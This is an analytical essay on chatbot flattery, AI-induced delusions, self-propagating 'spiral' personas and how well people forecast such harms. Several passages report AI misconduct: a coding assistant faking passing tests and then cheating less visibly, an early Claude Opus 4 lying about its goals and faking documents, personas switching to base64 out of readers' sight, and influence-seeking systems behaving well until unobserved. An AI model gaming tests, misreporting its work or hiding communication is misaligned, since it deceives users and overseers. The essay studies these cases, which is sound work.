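Guilt is the least covert of the three, though it is many people's first example of manipulation. A user can see the request in a chatbot's complaint of neglect, and people in the goodbye study often stayed because they were annoyed. The test of awareness and agreement would class this as coercion, which is an odd word for it because anyone can close the app. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) makes the general point that manipulation is usually covert, but that covertness is sometimes a misleading guide to it. Whether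 the influence exploits a person's judgement seems a better test, since guilt can work on people who see exactly what is happening.

The third case is a coding assistant that reports passing tests it has faked. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares describe a user who caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks in this way in 2025. The model apologised, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. One would expect a system with intent to adapt to the user's checks like this, though this is one person's account.

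Some definitions of manipulation require an aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them, and lists psychosis among the possible consequences. Most of the known delusion cases would fit this definition only if an undisclosed reward signal counts as a hidden objective. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques when someone uses them "purposefully", which leaves a similar question for the courts. Carroll and colleagues note that financial regulators have disagreed about intent, since market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in Britain.

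The British approach seems better for protecting users. Someone whose chatbot talks him out of taking his medication is just as badly off whether or not it had an aim, and nobody yet knows how to measure a model's intent reliably. But intent matters a great deal for predicting what a system will do next. If a chatbot flatters out of habit, training the habit away should stop the flattery, whereas a system that flatters to get something may look for another way to get it.

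### Christiano's two failures

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, drew a related distinction before any of the documented harms. His post *What failure looks like*, published on LessWrong in March 2019, described two ways AI could go wrong.

In the first, AI makes people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Similarly, Christiano wrote, it is easier to reduce someone's feeling of uncertainty than to increase their knowledge, and easier to improve the satisfaction they report than to help them live a good life. Over time, he argued, society would come to be run by systems pursuing the easier goals, and human reasoning would lose its influence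 over society's direction.

In the second, training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. Some of the resulting systems might seek influence, and these would score well too, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They would behave well until they no longer needed to. A Vox article took "influence" to mean influence over people's opinions. One reader of Christiano's essay corrected this, explaining that the word refers to power and numbers, and that the essay's argument is that anything that tries to increase its own power and numbers will tend to become common, as living things have.

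The documented harms mostly resemble the first failure. The Ontario man who thought he had found a groundbreaking formula became certain without learning anything. Christiano also expected that for a while people would notice such problems and improve the measurements, and OpenAI did roughly that after the GPT-4o update. But his warning was about whole societies losing control of their future, and harm to individual users is weak evidence for that.

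The alignment community disagreed about where mass manipulation belonged in this scheme. Wei Dai's line about memetic warfare driving everyone insane comes from a reply to Christiano's essay. Christiano classed such warfare as a separate problem from failing to make AI do what people intend. Dai thought it looked more like an extreme case of getting what one measures, and his view better fits what happened with flattery.

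The second failure is hard to rule out because its early stages would look much like the first. Christiano wrote that influence-seeking systems would begin by making themselves useful, and might "try to help people feel happy". He also saw no clean line between a system whose measure of success has broken down and one that was never pursuing that measure. The two should behave differently when pleasing a user would reduce the system's influence. Suppose a woman tells her chatbot that she is happily switching to a rival product. A system that maximises her approval would congratulate her, and one that seeks influence would try to change her mind. Companion chatbots that plead with departing users behave like the influence-seeking system, but a reward for longer conversations would explain their behaviour just as well.

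Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes today's models as somewhere between having an aim and not having one. They routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as training on the test questions or playing down problems in their work. This behaviour is still somewhat incoherent, but it increasingly resembles a motive to do well in training and evaluations. A related essay, *Fitness-Seekers*, distinguishes wanting reward from wanting influence after release, and distinguishes both from a habit that training happened to reinforce. Most flattery is probably such a habit.

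### Chatbots that speak for themselves

Some chatbots have urged their users to act on behalf of chatbots, which comes closer to seeking influence. Kokotajlo's 2021 story has a section on "chatbot class consciousness", named after Marx's term for workers' awareness of their common interests. In the story, people ask chatbots whether they have feelings and what being a chatbot is like. The chatbots learn to talk about their feelings "in whatever way is positively reinforced". Their early answers embarrass the companies, which train them to give an official answer. Dissatisfied users then look for something else. If the story is right about how chatbots learn to talk about their feelings, a chatbot's account of its desires is mainly evidence of what its training rewarded.

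Adele Lopez (2025) described something similar in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, posted on LessWrong that September. Lopez had searched through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, to find out how chatbots were interacting with users who had lost touch with reality. Most of the users turned out not to be psychotic. They believed they had "awakened" a persona, a character that the chatbot played, which wrote at length about spirals, recursion and its own consciousness.

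Typically, a user began posting about the persona in the spring of 2025, and by the summer the chatbot was writing almost everything that appeared under the user's name. Many of these pairs took up projects. Some campaigned for AI rights, and others spread "seeds" (prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots) or "spores" (files that preserve one persona so that it can continue elsewhere). Many also published manifestos explicitly meant to reach the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a similar persona.

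Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a surge at the beginning of April, nearly all involving GPT-4o. The surge began before the late-April update that made the model more flattering, so Lopez suspects an update of 27 March instead. Hackenburg's group found the GPT-4o version from that March update much more persuasive than an earlier one, but no experiment has connected the two findings.

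The evidence that these personas had a purpose is weak. Lopez was struck that people with very different interests ended up with the same themes, apparently independently. But almost all of them were talking to the same model, and one model tends to give similar answers to similar questions. In one case, two personas switched to base64, an encoding that people can't easily read. Lopez decoded the messages and found, among other things, commitments to non-violence. Lopez's best guess is that the behaviour was mostly parasitic without being planned, and that the personas themselves were typically not malicious.

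One commenter doubted even that much, and suggested the users were acting from "misguided altruism". Someone who believes a conscious being is trapped in a chat window has an ordinary reason to help it. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to a study of Christianity that describes how the Bible is copied but never mentions what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a parasite's host can be perfectly willing, and that the personas had also inflated their users' sense of their own importance.

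The evidence about how far the personas spread from person to person is no better. Lopez gave no count of cases and could see only what people had posted in public. Even a count wouldn't show how many cases came from spread. If 900 cases arose directly in conversation with GPT-4o and each case led on average to 0.1 others, the total would be 900/(1 − 0.1), or 1,000. If only 100 arose directly and each case led on average to 0.9 others, the total would be 100/(1 − 0.9), also 1,000. Spread accounts for 100 of the cases in the first scenario and 900 in the second. Lopez noticed a decline after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, which slightly favours the first scenario, but seeds may also have worked best on GPT-4o, in which case removing it would have reduced spread too.

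In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas, another LessWrong contributor, argues that looking for the persona's purpose is a mistake, because the pattern of text is what reproduces and the persona is more like a symptom. A pattern that gets people to post it will become more common than one that doesn't, even if the persona sincerely wants only friendship. Christiano's second failure also works by selection, so the spiral personas could be a small, weak example of it in which nothing seeks influence on purpose.

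Douglas predicted that the patterns would split into distinct strains within about a year, and that those spread through public posts would do more harm than those that depend on a long private relationship. If the patterns all still looked alike in late 2026, that would count against the theory. It is now late 2026, but there is no count from 2025, so there is little to compare the present with.

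If the internet fills up with chatbots describing their awakening, a later model may learn that this is how chatbots talk, without anyone intending it. When Collier raised the spiral personas in 2026, Kokotajlo called them one good example of what he had meant. But he thought he deserved less credit for how the idea had taken on a life of its own, since he hadn't predicted "the feedback loop where it goes into the training data". To show that this loop exists, researchers would need to compare a model trained on such posts with one trained without them. Lopez and Douglas both recommend that companies filter the posts out, which is a sensible precaution even if the danger turns out to be small.

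### What the delusions show about alignment

The delusion cases have become evidence in a larger argument about whether companies can give AI the goals they intend. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that they can't. ChatGPT will readily explain that flattering someone on the edge of psychosis is harmful and describe how to avoid it, yet it has flattered such people in long conversations. OpenAI didn't want this and spent months trying to stop it. Training therefore failed to make the model act as its developers wanted, even though it understood what they wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same failure in a far more capable system to be fatal.

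Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a man called John who agrees that it is wrong to tell vulnerable friends they are geniuses with secret knowledge, but keeps telling them so. Nobody should give John a great deal of power, even if all his friends were already unwell. The argument about chatbots likewise doesn't depend on how many people they have harmed, or on whether those people would have become ill anyway.

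They concede that the models don't seem to be strategic about causing psychosis. For example, when a hedge fund manager came under ChatGPT's influence, it didn't get him to pay other vulnerable people to use it. They also expect companies to suppress most of the problem eventually. They allow that six hours into a conversation, a model may have trouble using what it knows at the start of a new one. But they think it more likely that training gave the models a mixture of strange drives that usually happen to produce helpful behaviour.

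A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI made a defective product. It trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval and got a model that sought approval. The training worked, but the target was wrong. A firm that gets bad contracts because it pays its salesmen for every contract they sign can change the bonus without supposing that the salesmen have alien minds. OpenAI has had some success with this approach. On its own tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent with GPT-5.

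But a bad reward signal at one company doesn't explain everything. Journalists tested Gemini, the chatbot that corrected the Ontario man, and found that it could also slip into encouraging delusions. Many models seem to drift from their intended behaviour in long conversations, although no company set out to reward that. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training produces behaviour nobody chose. It doesn't show that the behaviour comes from a drive, since a model that merely continues the conversation would do the same.

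Others blame commercial incentives. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, claims that OpenAI's safety team flagged a version of GPT-4o as excessively sycophantic, that people who tested it came back more often, and that the company released it anyway. OpenAI's own account mentions only testers who thought the model felt slightly off. If the post is right, the flattery did serve an aim, which was the company's. Better alignment techniques wouldn't help much in that case, because a company could use them to build a chatbot that more reliably kept people using it.

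These explanations are compatible. A company can choose a tempting reward and then get side effects it never wanted. The disagreement is about whether repairs will last. If the fault was a bad target, better targets and tests should fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect each patch to hide one symptom while others appear. Flattery has declined since 2025, but they predicted that too, so the decline can't settle the disagreement. It would be more useful to test whether a model that has learned not to encourage delusions also stops encouraging, say, a gambler's system for beating roulette, without separate training. If such repairs regularly carried over, that would suggest training can instil something more general than a list of forbidden mistakes.

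So far, the delusion cases show that a model can describe good behaviour without reliably producing it, and that a determined company may need many months to narrow the gap. That is a good reason not to give such a model much unsupervised power, but the cases are not enough to support the claim about strange drives.

### Deceiving people to reach a goal

The clearest signs of deliberate deception come from models working on tasks or in tests designed to tempt them. Anthropic published examples in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an early version lied about its goals, faked legal documents and left itself secret notes. The testers' instructions invited this kind of reasoning, and Anthropic judged the released version to be roughly in line with other companies' models.

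In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the release was cancelled because the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within what it was authorised to do and at reporting what it had done.

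A model's false report may be a mistake rather than a lie. One way to tell is to check whether the errors favour the model. If it gives 100 false accounts of its work and about half make the work look worse than it was, they are probably mistakes. If 95 make it look better, the errors have a systematic cause. But that cause might only be a habit, learned because the people or programs that graded the model gave good news higher grades. The habit would then be similar to flattery, since a false report of success also tells users what they want to hear. Unlike with flattery, the user may then act on the report by installing the software or paying the invoice.

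## What the record says about forecasting social harms

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a LessWrong post by Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage, is the most systematic grading of any of these warnings. Spicer listed the statements about 2022, 2023 and 2024 in Kokotajlo's 2021 story that could reasonably count as predictions, and scored each for correctness and difficulty. Correctness was 0 for clearly wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 for clearly right. Difficulty ran from 1 to 5, with 1 for claims that were already common knowledge, 3 for speculative claims in line with a trend, and 5 for claims with no trend to go on.

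| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The bottom row and the last column are calculated from the yearly counts. Spicer's own bottom row has 8 and 6 instead of 9 and 7, so it doesn't add up to 35. The post also gives a slightly higher average of 1.43. Either way, just over half of the predictions were right and a fifth were wrong, which is impressive for a story written more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

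The scores are largely Spicer's own judgement. Spicer spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland. Lifland was not a neutral reviewer, having co-written *AI 2027*, a later scenario about rapid AI progress, with Kokotajlo. Another grader would have given different scores. For example, Spicer counted the prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among the most impressive, while Collier listed it among the misses because companies did train some.

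Spicer also overlooked a prediction about persuasion until a language model picked it out. In the story, the first major use of AI trained to shift people's opinions is to reduce vaccine hesitancy in 2022, but this appears in the part about 2024.

Spicer's impression from skimming the list was that specific technical claims had done better than claims about society. The post doesn't score the two separately, but the impression fits Kokotajlo's miss on propaganda. However, *2025 in AI predictions*, which checks forecasts by many people, marks several technical ones as false. One person expected a model to score 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2 per cent.

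### Later gradings

Collier's 2026 interview covers all of Kokotajlo's story, but Kokotajlo assessed his own predictions and nobody scored them. He conceded that he was wrong about propaganda and said he had sometimes been too cautious. For example, the story has hundreds of millions of people regularly talking to chatbots by 2026, and the real number was already higher.

Some forecasters are less frank about their misses. *Assessing Kurzweil* used outside assessors to check the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions and concluded that he was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

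In early 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, also graded the first part of *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. One of the descriptive predictions was that by late 2025 chatbots in real use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Gemini telling a user to die.

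The graders considered one possible counterexample, from July 2025, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They didn't mention Adam Raine's death, the GPT-4o update or the delusion cases, all from 2025. They might reply that the prediction was only about unprovoked shocking messages. But people can recognise that sort of incident from a single screenshot, whereas the year's worst harms built up over thousands of messages, most of which looked harmless.

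### The comparison with Asimov

Spicer took the scoring scale from a 2022 study by Arb Research, which had used it to grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had commissioned the study and wrote about it in *the track record of futurists seems fine*. He wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict the distant future when they haven't been selected for being right, so he chose three writers famous for their stories. The researchers graded only their non-fiction.

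Asimov's average for correctness was 0.82, well below Kokotajlo's. The gap was smaller when Spicer multiplied correctness by difficulty, which gave Kokotajlo 3.37 and Asimov 2.50. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, while none of the Kokotajlo predictions that Spicer graded were for even three and a half years ahead. Kokotajlo's scores fell by about 0.27 a year, and at that rate they would reach Asimov's average in 2025, four years after Kokotajlo wrote the story. There are too few predictions for each year to take that trend very seriously, but it suggests that Asimov had a much harder task. Asimov also put less work into his predictions, since most were casual remarks with no probabilities and little reasoning.

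A fairer test would compare Kokotajlo with other people who wrote in 2021 about the same years. In a LessWrong comment, Thane (2025) asked whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found the story a "somewhat-boring default prediction". If so, Kokotajlo deserves credit for writing down what his circle expected, but less for seeing further than it did. This is hard to tell without a record of what those people expected.

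### Remembered hits and forgotten misses

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser complained in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that most arguments about long-range forecasting were anecdotal, with believers listing a few forecasts that came true and sceptics listing a few that failed badly. Kokotajlo's story gives both sides plenty of examples. Admirers can cite the fact that he foresaw models writing notes to themselves before answering, and restrictions on selling chips to China. Sceptics can cite his prediction that a coalition of Mormons would build their own internet.

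Spicer avoided this problem by grading every prediction in a document, but someone still has to choose the document. Suppose 50 people each write a scenario with ten predictions, and each prediction has an even chance of coming true. Any one author has about a 5.5 per cent chance of getting at least eight right, but there is about a 94 per cent chance that at least one of the 50 will. Readers will remember that author and forget the other 49. Kokotajlo told Collier that full scenarios are quite rare, so this kind of luck probably explains less of his success. Short warnings on forums number in the thousands, so luck could explain much more of their success.

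Hindsight also makes the harms look easier to predict than they were. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, remarks in Harvard Kennedy School's *how should policymakers use forecasting* that people often predict poorly and then are very confident in the explanations they construct afterwards. It now seems obvious that flattery and very long conversations would be dangerous for someone close to psychosis. In 2021 Kokotajlo imagined chatbots that stalled to keep people talking. Yet he expected that in 2024 the number of chatbot users would grow more slowly and the hype would fade as the unrealistic hopes of the previous two years failed to come true.

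### Vague words and connected stories

Tetlock also objects to phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance. Well-known experts have little reason to be more precise, because an explicit number can only damage their reputation. Some predictions are too vague to grade. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, judged this to be true of the futurist John Naisbitt's, and Kurzweil's assessors found slightly more than a tenth of his predictions impossible to decide.

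Østergaard's 2023 editorial has a milder form of this problem, because he gave no estimate of how many people chatbots would make delusional. Either ten cases worldwide or half a million would have proved him right, but they would call for very different responses from a health ministry.

Scenarios raise a further difficulty because they describe one way things might go, but readers grade them as lists of forecasts. The events in a scenario also depend on one another. In Kokotajlo's scenario, cheap censorship drives people off the large platforms. Their departure splits the internet, which in turn produces politicians who can hardly govern. If the censorship never comes, the rest probably won't either, and a grader who counts each event separately will record several misses for one mistake. One correct guess can likewise produce several hits. The 35 predictions in Spicer's table are therefore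 fewer than 35 independent tests.

### Warnings that change the outcome

If OpenAI had followed Barnes's 2021 advice and kept customers' ratings out of its training, the flattery of April 2025 might never have happened, and the warning would now look exaggerated. This kind of warning does more good when companies heed it, but forecasters then get no credit for it.

In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), some participants doubted that AI would ever cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Their forecasts depend partly on how governments respond to events that haven't happened yet. China and several American states have begun to regulate emotional dependence on chatbots, so forecasts of that harm also depend partly on what governments do.

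### Harms that nobody measures in the same way

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University survey in which 27 per cent of American adults used AI for social, emotional and personal purposes, including entertainment. Shimabukuro (2026) compares this with a February Pew survey in which 10 per cent of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4 per cent for companionship.

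If someone had predicted in 2021 that a fifth of American adults would have an AI companion by 2026, the prediction would have been too low by Elon's measure and five times too high by Pew's figure for companionship. Barnes's predictions about companions have the same weakness, and a grader who wanted to praise or dismiss them could choose a survey that supported either verdict.

### Five conditions and several routes

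To forecast how well models will do on a test, one mainly has to judge how capable they will become. For a social harm, several other things have to go wrong as well. In the delusion cases, there were five conditions, and the probabilities below are invented to show how they combine:

- a model that can agree fluently and at length (90 per cent)
- a product that offers it to everyone at any hour (80 per cent)
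- an incentive that pushes it towards agreement (80 per cent)
- vulnerable people who use it heavily (70 per cent)
- safeguards that fail to catch the problem (60 per cent)

If each figure is the probability of a step given the earlier ones, the chance of all five is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 24 per cent. The harm is therefore unlikely even though every step is more likely than not. A forecaster who considers the steps one at a time can easily miss this, because each sounds reasonable.

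But people can come to harm by more than one route. A similar delusion might develop through a companion app, a general assistant, a search engine, a video game or a talking toy. If each of these five routes independently had a 24 per cent chance of leading to harm, the chance that at least one would do so is about 75 per cent. In practice, the routes would share some conditions. If all five depend on the same capability and the same incentive, the chance falls to about 63 per cent, and adding more routes can never raise it above 72 per cent, the chance that both conditions are met (0.9 × 0.8).

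This helps explain why vague warnings about chatbots so often seem to come true. A warning that chatbots will harm somebody somehow is probably right, whereas a detailed forecast of one route to harm is probably wrong, but a company can't do much with the vague warning. The most useful warnings are specific enough to act on but cover more than one route. In the advice about customer feedback, Barnes identified an incentive that several routes share, so acting on it would have reduced the risk from all of them.

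A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to show which conditions must occur together to cause an accident and which alternatives lead to the same one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a 2024 study that applied fault trees to AI, using language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports. This method works backwards from accidents that have already happened. To forecast with a fault tree, someone has to identify the possible routes to an accident beforehand and estimate the probability of each step. Both are much harder when the steps include human behavior, such as the habits of lonely people.

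### Ethicists and psychiatrists

Other groups paid more attention to products and users than alignment researchers did, so one might expect them to have forecast these harms better.

The best evidence about AI ethicists is indirect. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared three collections: 967 risks that researchers had named in 43 published frameworks, about 37,000 mentions of risks by developers in the documents that accompany their models, and the AI Incident Database, which held 869 incidents by January 2025, drawn mostly from the news.

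| Share of each collection | Researchers | Developers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 7% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Malicious use, including fraud and manipulation | 17% | 4% | 22% |

Researchers gave overreliance more than ten times as much attention as developers did. Its share of researchers' attention also exceeded its share of incidents, but this doesn't necessarily mean they worried too much, because a person who gradually gives up friends for a chatbot rarely makes the news. Overreliance accounted for two per cent of the 869 incidents, or about 17, whereas OpenAI's own estimate implied that more than a million people a week showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Rao and colleagues defend the researchers on similar grounds, arguing that slow harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace.

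Both groups paid too little attention to people who use AI to deceive others. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15 per cent of incidents, while AI pursuing its own goals, the alignment community's main concern, accounted for less than 1 per cent. The low share is evidence against a claim that such cases were already common by 2025, but the community's main warning was about more capable systems.

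The developers' record is poor because they usually didn't fill in the section on risks. About 64,000 of their documents had this section, but about 53,000 of those contained only the standard template.

The evidence on psychiatrists' forecasting is mainly Østergaard's editorial. It shows that someone with clinical experience could foresee the delusions in August 2023, but not that psychiatrists in general are good at forecasting the effects of technology. This is because a psychiatrist who tried ChatGPT that summer and saw nothing to worry about had no reason to publish an editorial.

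### Surveys and tournaments

Forecasting contests avoid many of these problems because the organisers fix the wording of the questions beforehand, ask for numerical forecasts and keep a record of the wrong ones. But the organisers have asked very few questions about chatbots harming their users.

Around the start of 2025, 421 people made forecasts about AI for the coming year. Most had some professional or academic experience in the field, and they typically expected rapid progress. An analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that their typical forecasts were close on several technical tests but much less accurate on revenue and public concern. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high. Nobody could score that question, because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April.

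The Forecasting Research Institute has run a larger panel since June 2025. Its experts are mainly computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy specialists. Some of the panel's questions are about society, but the answers won't be known for years.

| Question | Typical forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI rate persuasion risk as high by the end of 2025? | 40% chance | Void |
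| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem, 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship or emotional support every day, 2030 | 15% (from 6% in 2025) | Open |
| A single AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% chance | Open |

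The last question could miss the harms that chatbots have caused so far. If a thousand people killed themselves after separate conversations with the same chatbot, each death would count as a separate event, and none would reach the threshold. The participants mostly had other dangers in mind, such as cyberattacks and failures of power or water systems. The question about companionship is closer to the subject, but it measures use rather than harm.

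The best test of forecasting skill is an earlier tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Of the 169 participants, some were experts and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in previous contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that were settled first, on subjects such as renewable energy, bioweapons and AI's scores on technical tests.

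The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, though it wasn't clearly more accurate than the trend rule.

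The tournament results also suggest that technical progress is hard to forecast. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. People who underestimate capability this badly will probably also misjudge when the harms that depend on it will arrive.

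Accuracy on the settled questions was unrelated to what participants believed about risks to humanity by 2100. Someone who was right about flattery in 2021 has shown some understanding of how companies train their models, but on this evidence we can infer little about whether that person is also right about human extinction. When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his success should raise confidence in *AI 2027*, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

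### Anticipating harms before they happen

Airlines and other industries where accidents can kill people have long kept records of failures and used them to estimate future ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes this forecasting as established in other fields and the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage.

One obstacle to checking forecasts of AI harm is deciding which incidents count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the two best-known collections. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves AI. The OECD requires that AI led to harm, directly or indirectly, and keeps a separate category for events that could plausibly have led to it. A lawsuit alleging that a chatbot encouraged a suicide clearly fits the first definition, but fits the second only if the chatbot helped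 cause the death. The paper also argues that AI harms are so underreported that a database's count is probably a minimum for most kinds of harm, even if it includes some incidents wrongly.

Forecasts based on such counts can vary widely. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applied three statistical methods to the same data to predict the number of incidents involving deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images) over the next 12 months. The methods produced forecasts of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month. The lowest forecast had a range of 0 to 6 and the highest had a range of 12 to 21. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one must be badly wrong. Delusions would be even harder to predict this way, because newspapers never report most of them.

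Structured foresight starts from what people imagine instead of past cases. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, asked 106 Americans to write short stories about how personal chatbots might affect people and society. About 44 per cent of the stories included benefits to individuals and 38 per cent included harms. Some characters became so dependent on their chatbots that they ended up isolated, and one writer foresaw a falling birth rate. But several writers expected people with problems such as depression to benefit most from a chatbot's company. This expectation was right for some Replika users but badly wrong for others who were already unwell.

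These writers had no special expertise, and some of them described dependence more directly than most alignment researchers had. But they wrote after ChatGPT came out, when newspapers had already covered people's attachment to Replika. The researchers wanted to collect a wide range of hopes and fears and didn't ask how likely each one was. With enough stories, some will come true by chance, as with the 50 imaginary authors.

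Developers can get similar help while building a product. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that suggests possible harms of an AI application, some of them generated by a language model. Before using it, most participants in the study thought mainly about how their software might fail. Afterwards, they thought more about people who would never use the product, and about harms that lead to other harms. For a companion chatbot, that might mean considering how it affects a user's wife. This change is useful, but it isn't evidence that the harms people now imagine will occur.

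Only the tournaments, of all these methods, have a published record of accuracy. The simple rule that won there works by extending a series of past figures, and hardly any such series exist for chatbot harms. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of psychosis, suicidal planning and heightened attachment among its users. If it repeated those estimates every three months with the same definitions, tournaments could score forecasters on them within a year.
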